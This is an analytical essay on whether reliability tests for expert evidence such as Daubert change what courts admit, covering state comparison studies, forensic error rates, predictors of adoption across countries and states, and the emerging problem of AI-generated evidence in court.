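By the 2000s, challenges to expert evidence had become routine. *Timing and Disposition of Daubert Motions in Federal District Courts* (Cooper, 2015) examined 2,127 motions in 1,017 private lawsuits filed in 91 federal trial courts. Judges limited the expert in some way in 47% of the motions and excluded the testimony completely in 23%. Defendants won at least part of what they asked for in 50% of their motions, and plaintiffs in 40%. The institute that published the report has lawyers from Pfizer, General Electric and Walmart on its board, though the study's figures do not obviously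 favour companies.

### Comparing the states

Comparing states that switched tests with states that did not is better than a before-and-after comparison, which cannot separate the effect of a test from other changes at the time. But few state trial rulings are published, so researchers needed an indirect measure.

*Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (Cheng and Yoon, 2005) looks for an effect in defendants' choice of court. When someone sues a company from another state, the company can often move the case to federal court, a step called removal. The federal court applies the state's injury law but federal evidence rules. A defendant who thinks *Daubert* is stricter than general acceptance therefore has a reason to remove a case from a state that uses general acceptance. If the state adopts *Daubert*, that reason disappears and removals should fall.

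They started with Connecticut, which adopted *Daubert* in 1997, and the part of New York around Brooklyn and Long Island, which kept general acceptance. Defendants rarely removed cases to federal court in either place. In 1996, for example, they removed 48 of about 20,000 injury suits in Connecticut. Between 1994–96 and 1998–2000, the removal rate barely changed in Connecticut and rose by nearly a quarter in New York. That difference is what one would expect if *Daubert* were stricter, but it was not statistically significant. Connecticut is also a weak test, since its judges still rely mainly on general acceptance.

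Cheng and Yoon then compared sixteen states from 1994 to 2000, allowing for differences between states and between years. Adopting *Daubert* lowered the removal rate by an estimated 0.005 percentage points, effectively zero. They concluded that the choice of test makes no practical difference, and suggested that the *Daubert* decision had made judges more alert to bad science whatever their state's test. Their funding came largely from a trust created in the silicone breast implant litigation.

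Jurs and DeVito (2013), in *The Stricter Standard*, used the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They said Cheng and Yoon had miscalculated some removal rates. They also objected to including states such as Oregon, which had a similar test before the federal courts did, because adoption could not have the same effect there. They analysed about four million individual suits instead of one removal rate per state per year.

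They found that in thirteen states that still used the general acceptance test, the proportion of federal injury cases that defendants had removed from state court rose from 25.9% to 32.7% after the federal courts adopted *Daubert*. When a state later adopted *Daubert* itself, the proportion fell from 30.3% to 25.1%. Both changes are what one would expect if defence lawyers thought *Daubert* was stricter.

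The second effect is more informative because it compares states that switched with states that did not, but it is fragile. Jurs and DeVito found it significant when they measured removals as a share of federal cases, but not when they measured them as a share of state filings, as Cheng and Yoon had. It also disappeared when Jurs and DeVito changed the type of regression. The first effect has no comparison group, since every state faced the federal change at the same time. Analysing millions of suits also makes small differences look significant, but suits in the same state and year are not independent, because anything else that changes there affects them all.

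Plaintiffs' choices also affect the measure. According to Bernstein, a law professor who supports *Daubert*, some plaintiffs' lawyers make "heroic efforts" to keep cases out of federal court, which they can often do by also suing a local defendant. If plaintiffs also file fewer cases in federal court, removed cases make up a larger share of the federal cases that remain, even if defendants behave as before. The larger share would still suggest that lawyers consider *Daubert* strict, but it would reflect plaintiffs' choices rather than defendants'.

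The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The first effect Jurs and DeVito found was a rise in removals from 0.45% to 0.53% of state filings, or 0.08 percentage points. Even if state adoption had reversed that whole rise, Cheng and Yoon could easily have missed the change, because their 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.17. Their study therefore doesn't rule out an effect on removals, but any effect was too small for it to detect. Jurs and DeVito probably did detect a belief among lawyers that *Daubert* is stricter, but neither study measured what judges admitted.

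Helland and Klick (2012), in *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?*, came closer by looking at the experts lawyers hired in a large set of state civil cases. They found very little evidence that adopting *Daubert* changed the experts' observable characteristics, even in product liability cases, where business groups had complained most about junk science. This counts against the idea that lawyers in *Daubert* states replaced weak experts with better-qualified ones. But a reliability test is supposed to assess more than credentials, so a lawyer could respond by asking the same expert for better work, which would not show up in this kind of study.

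### Why the exclusion rate can mislead

Suppose lawyers offer 100 experts, 20 of whom use unsound methods. A lenient court excludes 5 of the 20, so juries hear 15 unsound opinions. A stricter court excludes three-quarters of unsound experts. Lawyers anticipate this and drop 12 of the 20 before trial, and the court then excludes 6 of the remaining 8. The exclusion rate rises only from 5% to about 7%, but juries hear 2 unsound opinions instead of 15.

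Some weak cases are never filed, and others settle early. In 1991–92 only about 3% of state injury cases went to trial. Published opinions cover a small and unusual part of the remaining cases, because judges write them mainly when a question is difficult or important. A commercial database that tracks rulings on experts held more than 219,000 opinions when researchers sampled it, and over 130,000 were missing from the two main legal databases.

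Counting rulings also gives them all equal weight, although a few, like those in *Rutledge*, can decide hundreds of lawsuits. In October, Law360's *Mealey's Daubert* (2026) reported that the Second Circuit had refused to reconsider its decision in that case.

Cheng and Yoon suggest that *Daubert* changed how judges think in every state. If so, comparing states would show little difference even if the decision had a large effect nationwide. This would explain why the federal before-and-after studies find a change and the state comparisons mostly do not. But a national trend unrelated to *Daubert* would produce the same results, and nobody has found a good way to tell which explanation is right.

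### How much depends on the judge

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state judges. Nearly all (91%) supported the gatekeeping role, but they disagreed about what *Daubert* was for. About a third (32%) thought the Supreme Court had meant to raise the threshold for admitting evidence, 23% thought it had meant to lower it, and most of the others thought it had meant to do neither. Many also misunderstood the error rate factor. Judges who understand the test so differently are unlikely to apply it in the same way.

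Politics accounts for some of the variation. *The Effects of Ideology on Federal Trial Judges' Decisions* examined injury cases from 1983 to 2003 and found that a judge's ideology predicted rulings on experts better than the arrival of *Daubert* did. A later study, *The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts*, used lawsuits in which several judges had ruled on the same plaintiffs' experts. Ideology still mattered, so the effect was not just a result of conservative and liberal judges seeing different witnesses.

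Who the parties are matters too. In a random sample of 811 federal rulings from 2015 to 2018, a party with a large institutional advantage over its opponent, such as the federal government against an individual, had about a 35% chance of getting an expert fully excluded. A party at the same disadvantage had a 13% chance. Conservative judges tended to favour the stronger party and liberal judges the weaker one.

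Even the stated standard varied between judges in the same court. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a defence group, reviewed decisions from 2020 and found that judges in Manhattan's federal district applied the more-likely-than-not standard in 12 cases, left it out in 25 and spoke of a liberal approach to admission in 13 (LCJ, 2021). The group was campaigning for the 2023 amendment and had reason to look for inconsistency, but these are simple counts that others can check.

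A strict judge can also exclude a lot of expert evidence under an older test. In *Wholey v. Amgen* (2024), a New York appeal court applied the general acceptance test from *Frye* and rejected the experts of a woman who blamed a rheumatoid arthritis drug for her tongue cancer. McConnell (2024), a defence lawyer, wrote that the case made him nostalgic for *Frye* and that New York's test was stricter than Rule 702 as timid federal judges apply it.

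### The gap between civil and criminal cases

The studies of criminal cases found almost no change. Jennifer Groscup and colleagues (2002) analysed 372 federal and 321 state criminal appeals from 1988 to 1999 and found no significant change in the rate at which courts admitted expert evidence after *Daubert*. Judges wrote more about reliability but said little about testing, error rates or peer review. Pamela Jensen (2003) looked at 32 state appeals over three kinds of scientific evidence and found that results varied widely between states, but not according to which test each state used.

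The contrast between criminal and civil cases is sharpest in Michael Risinger's (2000) study of rulings that cited *Daubert*. In federal civil appeals, defendants raised about 90% of the challenges to expert evidence and won about two-thirds of them. Criminal defendants who challenged the government's experts on appeal lost 61 times out of 67. They also lost 44 of their 54 claims that a judge had wrongly excluded their own expert.

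Appeals exaggerate the gap between civil and criminal cases. A company pays for each appeal and can choose its best arguments, while a convicted person has little to lose by raising a weak one. Prosecutors also cannot appeal an acquittal, so the count omits cases where a judge excluded a government expert and the defendant was acquitted as a result. But the gap between winning two-thirds of challenges and one in eleven is probably too large for these effects to explain entirely, and similar success rates in civil trial courts suggest that the civil figure is not just a product of appeals.

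There are several plausible reasons for the rest of the gap:

- **Money.** A drug company can hire an epidemiologist to take apart the plaintiff's study. Many criminal defendants rely on a public defender who needs a judge's permission to pay for an expert, and they may face a technique that no scientist outside the police laboratories has examined.
- **Appeals.** Federal prosecutors can appeal before trial against an order excluding their evidence. A defendant normally has to wait until after conviction. So a judge who excludes a government expert runs a greater risk of being reversed.
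- **Precedent.** Plaintiffs' experts often offer a new theory about a particular product. Prosecutors mostly offer methods that courts have admitted for decades, and a judge who rejects one of them casts doubt on past convictions.
- **Quality.** Prosecutors' evidence might simply be better. For DNA profiles from one person and for routine drug chemistry, it is.

A fingerprint case shows how strongly precedent can influence judges. In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, excluded fingerprint identifications as unreliable in *United States v. Llera Plaza*. *The Impact of Daubert on Forensic Science* (Fradella, O'Neill and Fogarty, 2004) reports that no court had done this before. Pollak reversed his decision nine weeks later.

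### What scientists said in 2009 and 2016

Two reports let us check whether prosecutors won because their evidence was better. One is *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, published in 2009 by the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science. Its committee, co-chaired by a federal appeal judge, concluded that DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The committee called the courts "utterly ineffective" at dealing with the problem and wanted Congress to create an independent institute for forensic science, which Congress never did.

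In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods that compare patterns, such as fingerprints and bite marks. It assessed whether each had "foundational validity", meaning that studies had shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate. For subjective methods, the council wanted validation studies with many examiners. DNA analysis met the standard for samples from one person or a simple mixture. Fingerprint analysis also met it, but with error rates higher than jurors might expect. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the false-match rate could be as high as one in 306 comparisons according to one study and one in 18 according to another. Bite-mark analysis fell far short, and the council advised against spending much money on trying to validate it. Firearms comparison fell short because only one suitable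 study existed.

So the quality of the evidence cannot explain the whole gap, since courts had been admitting bite marks and firearms matches along with DNA. The Justice Department rejected the council's criteria and in 2021 published a rebuttal, arguing that no single type of study is needed to show that a method is valid. Even if that is true, the department still needed to point to some other evidence of how often examiners were wrong.

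*The Myth of the Reliability Test* (Brandon Garrett and Chris Fabricant, 2018) examined 229 criminal cases in which a state court quoted the reliability requirement from the federal wording of 2000 and discussed it at least briefly. The courts nearly always admitted the evidence, usually because earlier courts had done so or because the expert was well qualified. Judges paid the rule the most attention in these cases, so they are unlikely to have been stricter in others. Garrett and Fabricant have a side in the debate (Fabricant litigates for the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people), but the pattern matches what Groscup's team found in the 1990s, and New Jersey's *State v. Lee* (2025) shows that it persisted.

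Judges have been more willing to limit what examiners say. Garrett, Eric Tucker and Nicholas Scurich (2024), in *Judging Firearms Evidence*, traced a century of rulings on firearms evidence and found judges had become more sceptical in recent years, often restricting how strongly an examiner could state a match. For instance, a judge might let the examiner say that a gun cannot be excluded but not that it fired the bullet, a restriction that a count of fully excluded testimony would miss.

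### Firearms comparison since 2016

Prosecutors reply that the criticism is out of date, and on firearms they have a good case. Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. In the one study that PCAST accepted, 218 examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns and declared 22 false matches. *Accuracy of Comparison Decisions by Forensic Firearms Examiners* (Keith Monson, Erich Smith and Eugene Peters, 2023) reported a second large study, in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. The estimated false-match rates were 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. A small number of examiners made most of the mistakes.

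These rates are close to the 1% in the first section's example. At that rate, a match is usually right if there are only a few possible sources but usually wrong if there are a thousand. So examiners clearly have skill, but a match alone cannot prove that a particular gun was used.

The main dispute is over inconclusive answers. In the first study, examiners answered "inconclusive" 735 times when the cartridge cases came from different guns. Whether these count as correct answers, as errors or not at all changes the result enormously:

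| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out, as PCAST did | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

The last figure is unfair to examiners, because an "inconclusive" answer does not accuse anyone. But the first is too favorable if examiners answer "inconclusive" more readily in a test than in casework, where they may feel pressure to help an investigation. The participants were volunteers who knew they were being tested. Mixing test samples into ordinary casework without telling the examiners would give a fairer measure, and some laboratories have begun to do this.

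### What it takes for a test to change practice

In one Maryland murder case, a new reliability test led to limits on expert testimony, but only on appeal. At Kobina Abruquah's trial, an examiner testified for the prosecution that bullets from the scene came from his gun. The courts first assessed this evidence under the general acceptance test. After Maryland adopted *Daubert* in 2020, the trial court reconsidered the evidence and admitted it again. In 2023 the state's highest court reversed by four votes to three and ordered a new trial. It held that studies of the method could support testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent with his gun, but not an unqualified claim that the gun had fired them.

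So the same evidence passed the new test in one court and failed it in another. Three things helped the defence. It had lawyers and experts who could explain the studies, researchers had measured error rates that the judges could argue about, and the appeal court was willing to look closely instead of deferring to the trial judge. Without such help, a judge in a busy criminal court is likely to follow precedent, which was the pattern in the 229 cases.

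Civil defendants in federal court usually have at least the first of these advantages, which is probably why the test had its clearest effect in their cases. For criminal defendants, money for independent experts may matter more than the wording of the rule, since judges rarely test a method that nobody has challenged. Better wording can still help when no studies exist. Under the 2023 federal text, the side offering the expert must show reliability, so missing error rates should count against the prosecution when it offers the expert. Under a looser rule, the defence has to prove that a method is unreliable, which is almost impossible when nobody has tested it.

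A new test also changes more where judges were previously lenient. The federal courts of the 1980s had much more room to become stricter than a state whose judges already applied general acceptance firmly. A new test may also affect research outside the courtroom. PCAST criticised firearms comparison for having only one suitable study, and a larger one followed within seven years. Bite-mark comparison has not improved in a similar way, and judges who keep admitting it give its practitioners little reason to try to improve it.

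## What predicts whether a country or state adopts a reliability test?

Reliability tests change what courts admit mainly when a well-equipped party uses them, but this does not explain why some legal systems adopted a test. The record suggests eight possible reasons: an organised group that benefits from the test, a way to adopt it without going through parliament, a decision-maker who does not have to pay for it, jury trials, an existing rule that judges can reinterpret, a public scandal, the lack of a cheaper substitute, and scientific capacity.

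The table covers the five countries and four American states that took different routes. The years run from the first published proposal for a test to the decision to adopt or reject it.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Proposer | Decider | Main beneficiary | Years from proposal to decision | Uptake on paper | Uptake in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Mass injury lawsuits | White House council, business groups | Supreme Court, then rule committees | Companies sued in civil cases | 2 (1991–93) | Full | Clear in civil cases, weak in criminal ones |
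| Canada | Judges' worry that jurors defer to scientists | Nobody outside the courts | Supreme Court | Criminal defendants, in principle | No separate proposal | Full for new or contested science | Uneven, little measured |
| England and Wales | Four appeals over unreliable experts | Parliamentary committee, then Law Commission | Ministers | Criminal defendants | 8 (2005–13), refused | Partial, as guidance | Uncertain |
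| Australia | Disputed image comparisons, later the Folbigg case | Academics, defence lawyers, Academy of Science | High Court and each parliament | Criminal defendants | 18 so far (since 2008) | None | Some exclusions on other grounds |
| India | None that led to a bill | Academics | Parliament, Supreme Court | Criminal defendants | 5 so far (since 2021) | None, only remarks in judgments | Occasional, as a matter of weight |
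| Florida | Business complaints about "junk science" | Business groups and legislators | Legislature, then state supreme court | Companies sued in civil cases | 6 (2013–19), after earlier failures | Full | Not measured |
| New Jersey | Mass injury lawsuits | Business and defence groups | State supreme court | Companies sued in civil cases | 18 (2000–18) | *Daubert* factors, without the federal wording | Uneven, corrected on appeal |
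| Wisconsin (2023 wording) | Federal amendment | Legislators | Legislature | Companies and criminal defendants | Under 1 (2025–26) | Full | Not measured |
| Maryland | A civil lawsuit | The parties | State's highest court | Civil and criminal defendants | No separate proposal | Full, by judgment | Limits on firearms testimony, on appeal |

### Who gains and who pays

If organised money drives the adoption of reliability tests, they should appear where companies face large lawsuits and be missing where the main beneficiaries would be criminal defendants. The American federal test fits this prediction. *The Draining of Daubert* (Schwartz and Silverman, 2006) cites a joint brief that the National Association of Manufacturers, the Business Roundtable, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and a product liability group filed in *Daubert*. In *The Daubert Counterrevolution*, Bernstein argues that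 critics had long complained about partisan experts, but courts became much stricter only when toxic-substance lawsuits threatened multibillion-dollar industries.

Business groups also pushed for reform in Florida. The state's Chamber of Commerce lobbied heavily for the 2013 bill, according to Jax Daily Record's *Senate backs tougher expert witness requirements* (2013), and said the old standard put Florida at a disadvantage against neighbouring states. Earlier attempts by business groups had failed. In New Jersey, the business group NJCJI says its urging led the state's supreme court to order the 2013 review of the rule. A coalition of New Jersey business organizations (2026) has since asked again for the federal wording.

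Canada adopted its test without an industry campaign, and three of the four main appeals that built it were criminal cases. Money also did not bring quick adoption in New Jersey, where the court has still not adopted the federal text. Part of the reason is that opponents are organised too. Bernstein wrote that plaintiffs' lawyers, often allied with prosecutors, had fought every attempt to bring the federal test to the states and had benefited from inertia. That alliance nearly stopped the Florida bill when a Senate committee voted 8 to 7 for an amendment the bill's supporters could not accept. The full Senate then passed the version they wanted by 30 to 9. Kritzer and Beckstrom also found adoption less likely in states that had passed a lot of tort reform, though their data end before the later legislative campaigns.

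The evidence on organised money is therefore mixed. Organised money matters most where a legislature has to act, since both legislatures in the table that enacted a test had business support, and no parliament has enacted one for criminal defendants alone.

Cost is another possible predictor. A body that must pay for extra hearings should refuse a test, while other bodies should be freer to adopt one. England is the clearest case. The Criminal Bar Association's *CBA Response to Law Commission re Expert Evidence* records that government departments objected to the cost in June 2010, nine months before the Law Commission published its bill. When ministers refused the bill in 2013, their written statement to Parliament mentioned only the cost of extra pre-trial hearings (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2013). American rule committees and the Supreme Court of Canada never had to fund the hearings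 they created.

The Florida legislature adopted the reliability test even though it had to find the money for it. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2013) reports that the state's prosecutors expected "a trial within a trial" and put the cost at $1.1 million. The public defenders, whose clients would bring many of the challenges, expected an insignificant effect. Legislative staff thought that hearings would increase while lawyers tested the new rule, then fall back to about the usual number, but they could not say when. The House passed the bill by 70 votes to 41.

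Florida's lawmakers and England's ministers both faced uncertain costs, but only the ministers treated the uncertainty as a reason to refuse, even though the English estimate showed a small saving. The obvious difference is that businesses were pressing for the Florida test, while the people most likely to gain in England were future defendants who did not yet know they would need it. The evidence on cost as a predictor is mixed too. Cost probably decides the matter when nobody powerful is asking for a test, and matters much less when a powerful group wants one.

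### Judges, committees and parliaments

Countries and states should adopt a reliability test sooner and more often when it doesn't need a vote in the legislature. The best evidence comes from places that tried to adopt the same or nearly the same text both with and without such a vote, because most other things stayed constant. In the United States, a bill to put a reliability test into Rule 702 failed in the Senate, and the judiciary's committees wrote one into the rule five years later. In England, a bill also failed, but within a year a rule committee and the Lord Chief Justice issued most of its contents as rules and guidance.

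Rule committees can also be timid. The UK Government noted that the English committee saw no current need to make judges define each expert's field before the expert testified, at least without a new statute. According to *Regularising the Regulator*, cost was one reason for not having judges chair meetings between experts.

In Florida, by contrast, the legislature acted first and judges delayed the change, because a court that can adopt a test on its own can also refuse one. Carlton Fields' *Florida Supreme Court Adopts the Daubert Amendments* recounts that the court declined to adopt the legislature's text as a procedural rule in 2017, then struck it down by four votes to three in October 2018 for infringing the court's own power to make rules. Seven months later, the court used that power to adopt the same text in *In Re* (2019). By then, three of the four judges in the majority had retired,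 as Crowell & Moring's *About Face* notes.

The evidence supports the hypothesis, within limits. Judges or their committees produced both national tests, and none of the five national parliaments has enacted one. But judges could have created a test in all five countries. English judges declined to create an "enhanced test" in *Reed*, Australia's High Court left the question undecided, and India's Supreme Court listed the *Daubert* factors without making trial judges apply them. Knowing that judges can create a test therefore helps predict how one is likely to arrive if they want it, but helps very little in predicting whether they will want it.

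Across countries, having a vague phrase to interpret in an existing rule is a poor predictor of whether courts adopt a reliability test. Judges found a test in the word "knowledge" in the American rule, but not in Australia's "specialised knowledge" or India's "specially skilled". Canada and England both had no statutory phrase to interpret, but Canada adopted a test and England did not. Wording predicts little better within the United States, where eighteen states share the 1975 wording but read it in different ways.

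Whether a state already had its own test is a better predictor of early adoption. The 2013 subcommittee of the New Jersey Supreme Court Committee on the Rules of Evidence counted eight states that had developed their own tests before *Daubert*. Only Oregon and Louisiana had since adopted the federal test, both because they thought it was virtually the same as their own. Most of the states without a test had changed their approach to match *Daubert*. The subcommittee reported that Minnesota objected to moving decisions about science from scientists to judges, and that North Carolina thought the test too strict. North Carolina's rule now has federal wording and New Jersey uses the *Daubert* factors, so a settled local test seems to delay adoption more than prevent it.

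### Juries

The usual justification for gatekeeping is that jurors may believe a doubtful expert. If that concern drives adoption, countries that use juries more should be more likely to adopt reliability tests. This holds at the extremes, since the United States uses juries in civil as well as criminal cases and has the most developed test, while India has almost no juries and no test.

The jury explanation does not fit the countries in between. Canada, England and Australia use juries in much the same way, yet Canada has a binding test, England has guidance and Australia has neither. Every American state has juries, so juries cannot explain why states differ. The evidence for the explanation is mixed and depends heavily on India, where several other explanations predict the same result. If India's Parliament or Supreme Court adopted a binding test even though India has no juries to protect,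 the jury explanation would lose most of its support.

### Scandals and cheaper substitutes

Scandals have not predicted adoption, although reformers often expect an injustice caused by a bad expert to force a change in the law. The American federal test came from lawsuits against companies, not from a wrongful conviction. England refused a test even after the *Clark*, *Cannings* and *Dallagher* cases. Canada's Supreme Court decided *Mohan* before the Morin report and long before the inquiry into Charles Smith. No Australian parliament has yet changed the rule on experts in response to the Folbigg case, although three years is a short time for that.

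Scandals do seem to lead to new institutions. Within a year of the Goudge report, Ontario had reorganised forensic pathology by statute. England eventually gave its Forensic Science Regulator legal powers, though the failure of the state laboratory contributed as much as any conviction. This makes sense because a scandal usually involves a particular witness or laboratory, which a government can supervise without changing the law of evidence.

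Such measures may also replace a test. If so, we would expect jurisdictions with a less burdensome alternative to reject a test and those without one to adopt it. England rejected a test and turned to procedural rules. Australia's law commissions preferred court rules and training in 2005, and New Jersey's committee recommended training instead of the federal text in 2026.

The Law Commission came to present the English substitute as a success, saying in *Expert evidence in criminal proceedings* that it achieved "a great deal by other means". It credits the new rules, a line of cases on very small DNA samples that it reads as requiring reliability, and the Advocacy Training Council's decision to base its teaching of barristers on the Commission's report. It considers the training at least as significant as the rules and the cases. Better cross-examination is a gain, but the Commission does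 not measure it and has an interest in seeing its own project as worthwhile. The approach has lasted, however. According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Expert Evidence in the Criminal Courts*, a later review of the criminal courts recommended keeping judges' scientific training under review and recruiting more digital forensic specialists.

The evidence is mixed on whether having a cheaper alternative leads a country to refuse a reliability test. An alternative makes refusal easier to defend, but there is little sign that it causes the refusal. India either refused a test or never considered one, and it also withdrew the bill that would have regulated DNA laboratories. Canada has both a test and new institutions. Training is available everywhere, so its availability cannot explain why some places adopted training but not a test. In England, the alternative came after ministers had already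 rejected the bill for a test over its cost.

### Laboratories and scientists

Strong science does not predict whether a country adopts a reliability test on paper. It could make adoption easier, since prosecutors would be able to meet the test, and India, with its vacant laboratory posts, fits that hypothesis. But England and Australia have plenty of scientists and no binding test, and Canada adopted its test while the pathologist Charles Smith was still giving flawed testimony in Ontario.

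It explains practice better, in a modified form. In 2026 New Jersey's supreme court unanimously held that a trial judge could not rely on a century of judicial acceptance when a defendant raised a substantive challenge to fingerprint evidence, and it ordered a full hearing before a special adjudicator. Ankney's *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator* reports that the defendant had supported the challenge with two national reports. The published research mattered, but anyone can read it. Indian defence lawyers could have cited the American report of 2009 but apparently did not. The difference seems to be whether defendants have lawyers who know that the research exists and can afford someone to explain it.

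### What 602 state policies can tell us

Five countries and a few states are a small sample, so it helps to know how policies usually spread. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed 602 policies through the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. For each year, they recorded which of the states without a policy adopted it and whether similar states already had. They measured similarity by geography, population and economy, presidential vote, and the party controlling the state's government. They put all these measures on the same scale, from −1 to +1, so the estimates can be compared directly.

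Until the 1990s, geography was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law, but since 2000 party has been a better one. In the 2010s, the estimate for party control was 0.64 in states where one party held the governorship and both houses, compared with 0.42 for geography and 0.20 for population and economy. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of adopting a law in a given year when adoption by similar states shows no pattern. If far more states under the same party have adopted the law than would be expected at random, the model puts the state's chance at about 9%. An equally strong pattern among neighbouring states raises it to about 7%.

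They found that state income and population did not reliably predict faster adoption, which is further reason to doubt that capacity drives the spread of a test. They also found that federal money did not settle which states adopt a policy. Under the 2010 health reform, the federal government paid at least 90% of the cost of extending Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. States that voted more Republican still tended to refuse, although a larger share of their people would have benefited.

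Party may also predict whether a state adopts a reliability test. All nine states that had adopted the 2023 federal wording by April 2026 voted for Donald Trump in 2024. Trump won 31 of the fifty states, so nine states picked at random would all be ones he won less than 1% of the time. Of the six states usually listed as keeping general acceptance, all but Pennsylvania voted for Kamala Harris. In Florida, a Republican governor appointed the new justices who changed the court's position.

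That is suggestive but limited evidence. All nine states already had some form of reliability test, so the pattern concerns new wording. Some acted through court orders, and the ACLU supported the change in Wisconsin. The pattern was also found by looking at the results first, and anyone who sorts fifty states in enough ways will find one that fits. Future adoptions can test it. Defence lawyers are seeking the wording in eleven more states, and if party matters, Illinois should be among the last to adopt it.

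Courts may also copy each other differently from legislatures, which produced most of the 602 policies. *Habitual offender sentencing and legal diffusion in state supreme courts* (Grasso, 2025) found that when state courts interpreted laws that lengthened sentences for repeat offenders, courts in very different states borrowed New York's rulings, with no geographic clustering. Grasso argues that they did so mainly to show that they agreed with a respected court. Many state judges followed *Daubert* in the 1990s for a similar reason, because the US Supreme Court had interpreted the same words that their own evidence rules used. Adoptions by legislatures since 2010 look more like the party pattern, so explanations that fit the early adopters may not fit the later ones.

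### What a handful of countries cannot show

DellaVigna and Kim studied hundreds of policies and still say that their findings are mostly descriptive and do not establish causes. Comparing five countries gives much weaker evidence. Eight yes-or-no factors can combine in 256 ways, and five countries can show at most five of these combinations. India differs from the other four in its juries, laboratories, legal aid and backlog, so we cannot tell from its history which of these mattered.

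A factor could also match the pattern of adoption by luck. If a coin toss decided whether each factor was present in each country, any one factor would match the pattern perfectly 1 time in 32. With eight factors, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is about 22%.

The answers also depend on what counts as adoption, and with only five countries, relabeling one can reverse a conclusion. If the 2014 English guidance counts, England is an adopter, and the case for judges and rule committees looks stronger. Most lists count Alaska as a *Daubert* state, but NCJI notes that its high court declined to follow *Kumho Tire* in extending the test to all experts.

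The five did not decide independently either. Canada's judges borrowed the *Daubert* factors, the English Law Commission modelled its first proposal on Rule 702, and Australian and Indian judges quoted the American case while declining to follow it. In *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, Matthews and Boehmke (2026) review 25 years of research on how policies spread and argue that similar decisions are not enough to show influence, since two governments may have the same problem. They list four ways one government's decision can affect another's: imitation, learning, coercion and competition. Of the 79 articles they reviewed, 30 did not measure influence between governments.

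There is direct evidence that reliability tests spread through imitation, learning and competition. Judges imitated the federal courts when they adopted the federal reading of identical words. New Jersey's committee hoped to learn when it waited in 2000 for the federal standard to become "well-defined". Georgia's statute and the Florida Chamber's campaign both refer to competition with other states. Nobody could coerce a state, because *Daubert* bound only federal courts. The five countries are therefore closer to one experiment, with four jurisdictions watching the first, than to five separate ones.

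A further difficulty is that the factors that predict adoption can change over time. Political party mattered little in the spread of American state policies up to 1999, but it mattered more over the next twenty years. The decisions in the table span both periods, running from 1993 to 2026.

### Predicting the rule and predicting its use

Subject to these cautions, a country or state is most likely to adopt a reliability test on paper where a small body already believes that juries need protection and can act without asking for money or votes. Where a legislature has to act, a well-organised sponsor matters more than the size of the cost. Scandals, suitable wording and strong laboratories add little to the prediction.

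The first conclusion would no longer hold if national parliaments began to enact general reliability tests while their judges kept refusing them. Events in Australia could test the second conclusion, that an organised sponsor matters. The Academy of Science is asking every parliament there for a reliability standard, and neither scientists nor convicted people are a powerful lobby. If two or three of those parliaments agreed within a few years, the second conclusion would be hard to defend. The claim about cost would also be hard to defend if American legislatures started rejecting bills with strong business support because of estimates like the one in Florida.

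Whether judges apply a reliability test after it is adopted depends on other factors. The Institute for Legal Reform, which supports the federal test, counted three-quarters of the states as having moved to the *Daubert* approach by 2021, but warned that some judges had not changed their practice. It blamed appeal courts that tended to reverse judges for excluding experts. The best predictors of use are the three things that helped the defence in Maryland's firearms case: capable lawyers and experts, published error rates and an attentive appeal court.

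Money alone does not ensure that lawyers use a reliability test. Doctors and hospitals usually have insurers to pay for their defence, and nothing in *Daubert* exempts doctors. But *Trust Me I'm a Doctor* (Coscia 2020) calls malpractice lawsuits a "*Daubert*-free zone" because lawyers seldom use the test to challenge experts in them. The paper attributes this partly to passive lawyers and judges, and partly to most states judging a doctor's care by what other doctors customarily do. Defence lawyers may also be reluctant to challenge experts for relying on custom when their own expert relies on it too.

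The prediction about practice is that a reliability test gets used when one side has the means and a reason to invoke it, and when research provides grounds for a challenge. A study of trial rulings could refute this by showing that criminal defendants with money for independent experts succeed no more often than those without, or that judges restrict untested methods just as often when nobody produces research against them.

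## Is the same pattern appearing with evidence produced by AI?

Courts have begun to receive conclusions reached by programs instead of human experts, such as a match between a suspect's face and a photograph, a list of the key contacts on a seized phone or a measure of how alike two paintings are. The rules for such evidence are recent enough to serve as a test of predictions drawn from the history of expert evidence, and much of the pattern is repeating. American judges drafted a reliability test for AI output and then put it on hold. Canadian judges have issued guidance, while England, Australia and India still rely mainly on older rules about machines and records. The American delay fits the pattern least well, because the committee responsible needs neither a budget nor a vote in Congress.

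### The gap in Rule 702

Rule 702 governs witnesses. If an expert uses AI to form an opinion, the judge must decide whether that use was reliable. But a party can also offer the output through someone who, in the words of Furman, merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works, or without any witness, because another rule lets a certificate authenticate computer records. In both situations it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies.

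Other rules do little to help. The hearsay rule excludes many statements made outside court because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. It probably does not cover a program's output, and nobody could cross-examine a program anyway. Under the rules on authenticity, the judge considers whether a process produces an accurate result, but need only find that a reasonable jury could think so.

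Suppose police use a face recognition program to compare a photograph with a database of one million faces, including the culprit's. The program always finds the culprit, but it also wrongly matches one innocent face in 100,000. The search returns about ten innocent people along with the culprit, so any one match has about a 9% chance of being right. The officer who ran the search can truthfully testify that the system reported a match without knowing the database's size or the false-match rate. The officer will then be unable to answer a defence lawyer who asks about them, and the jury may take the match as close to proof.

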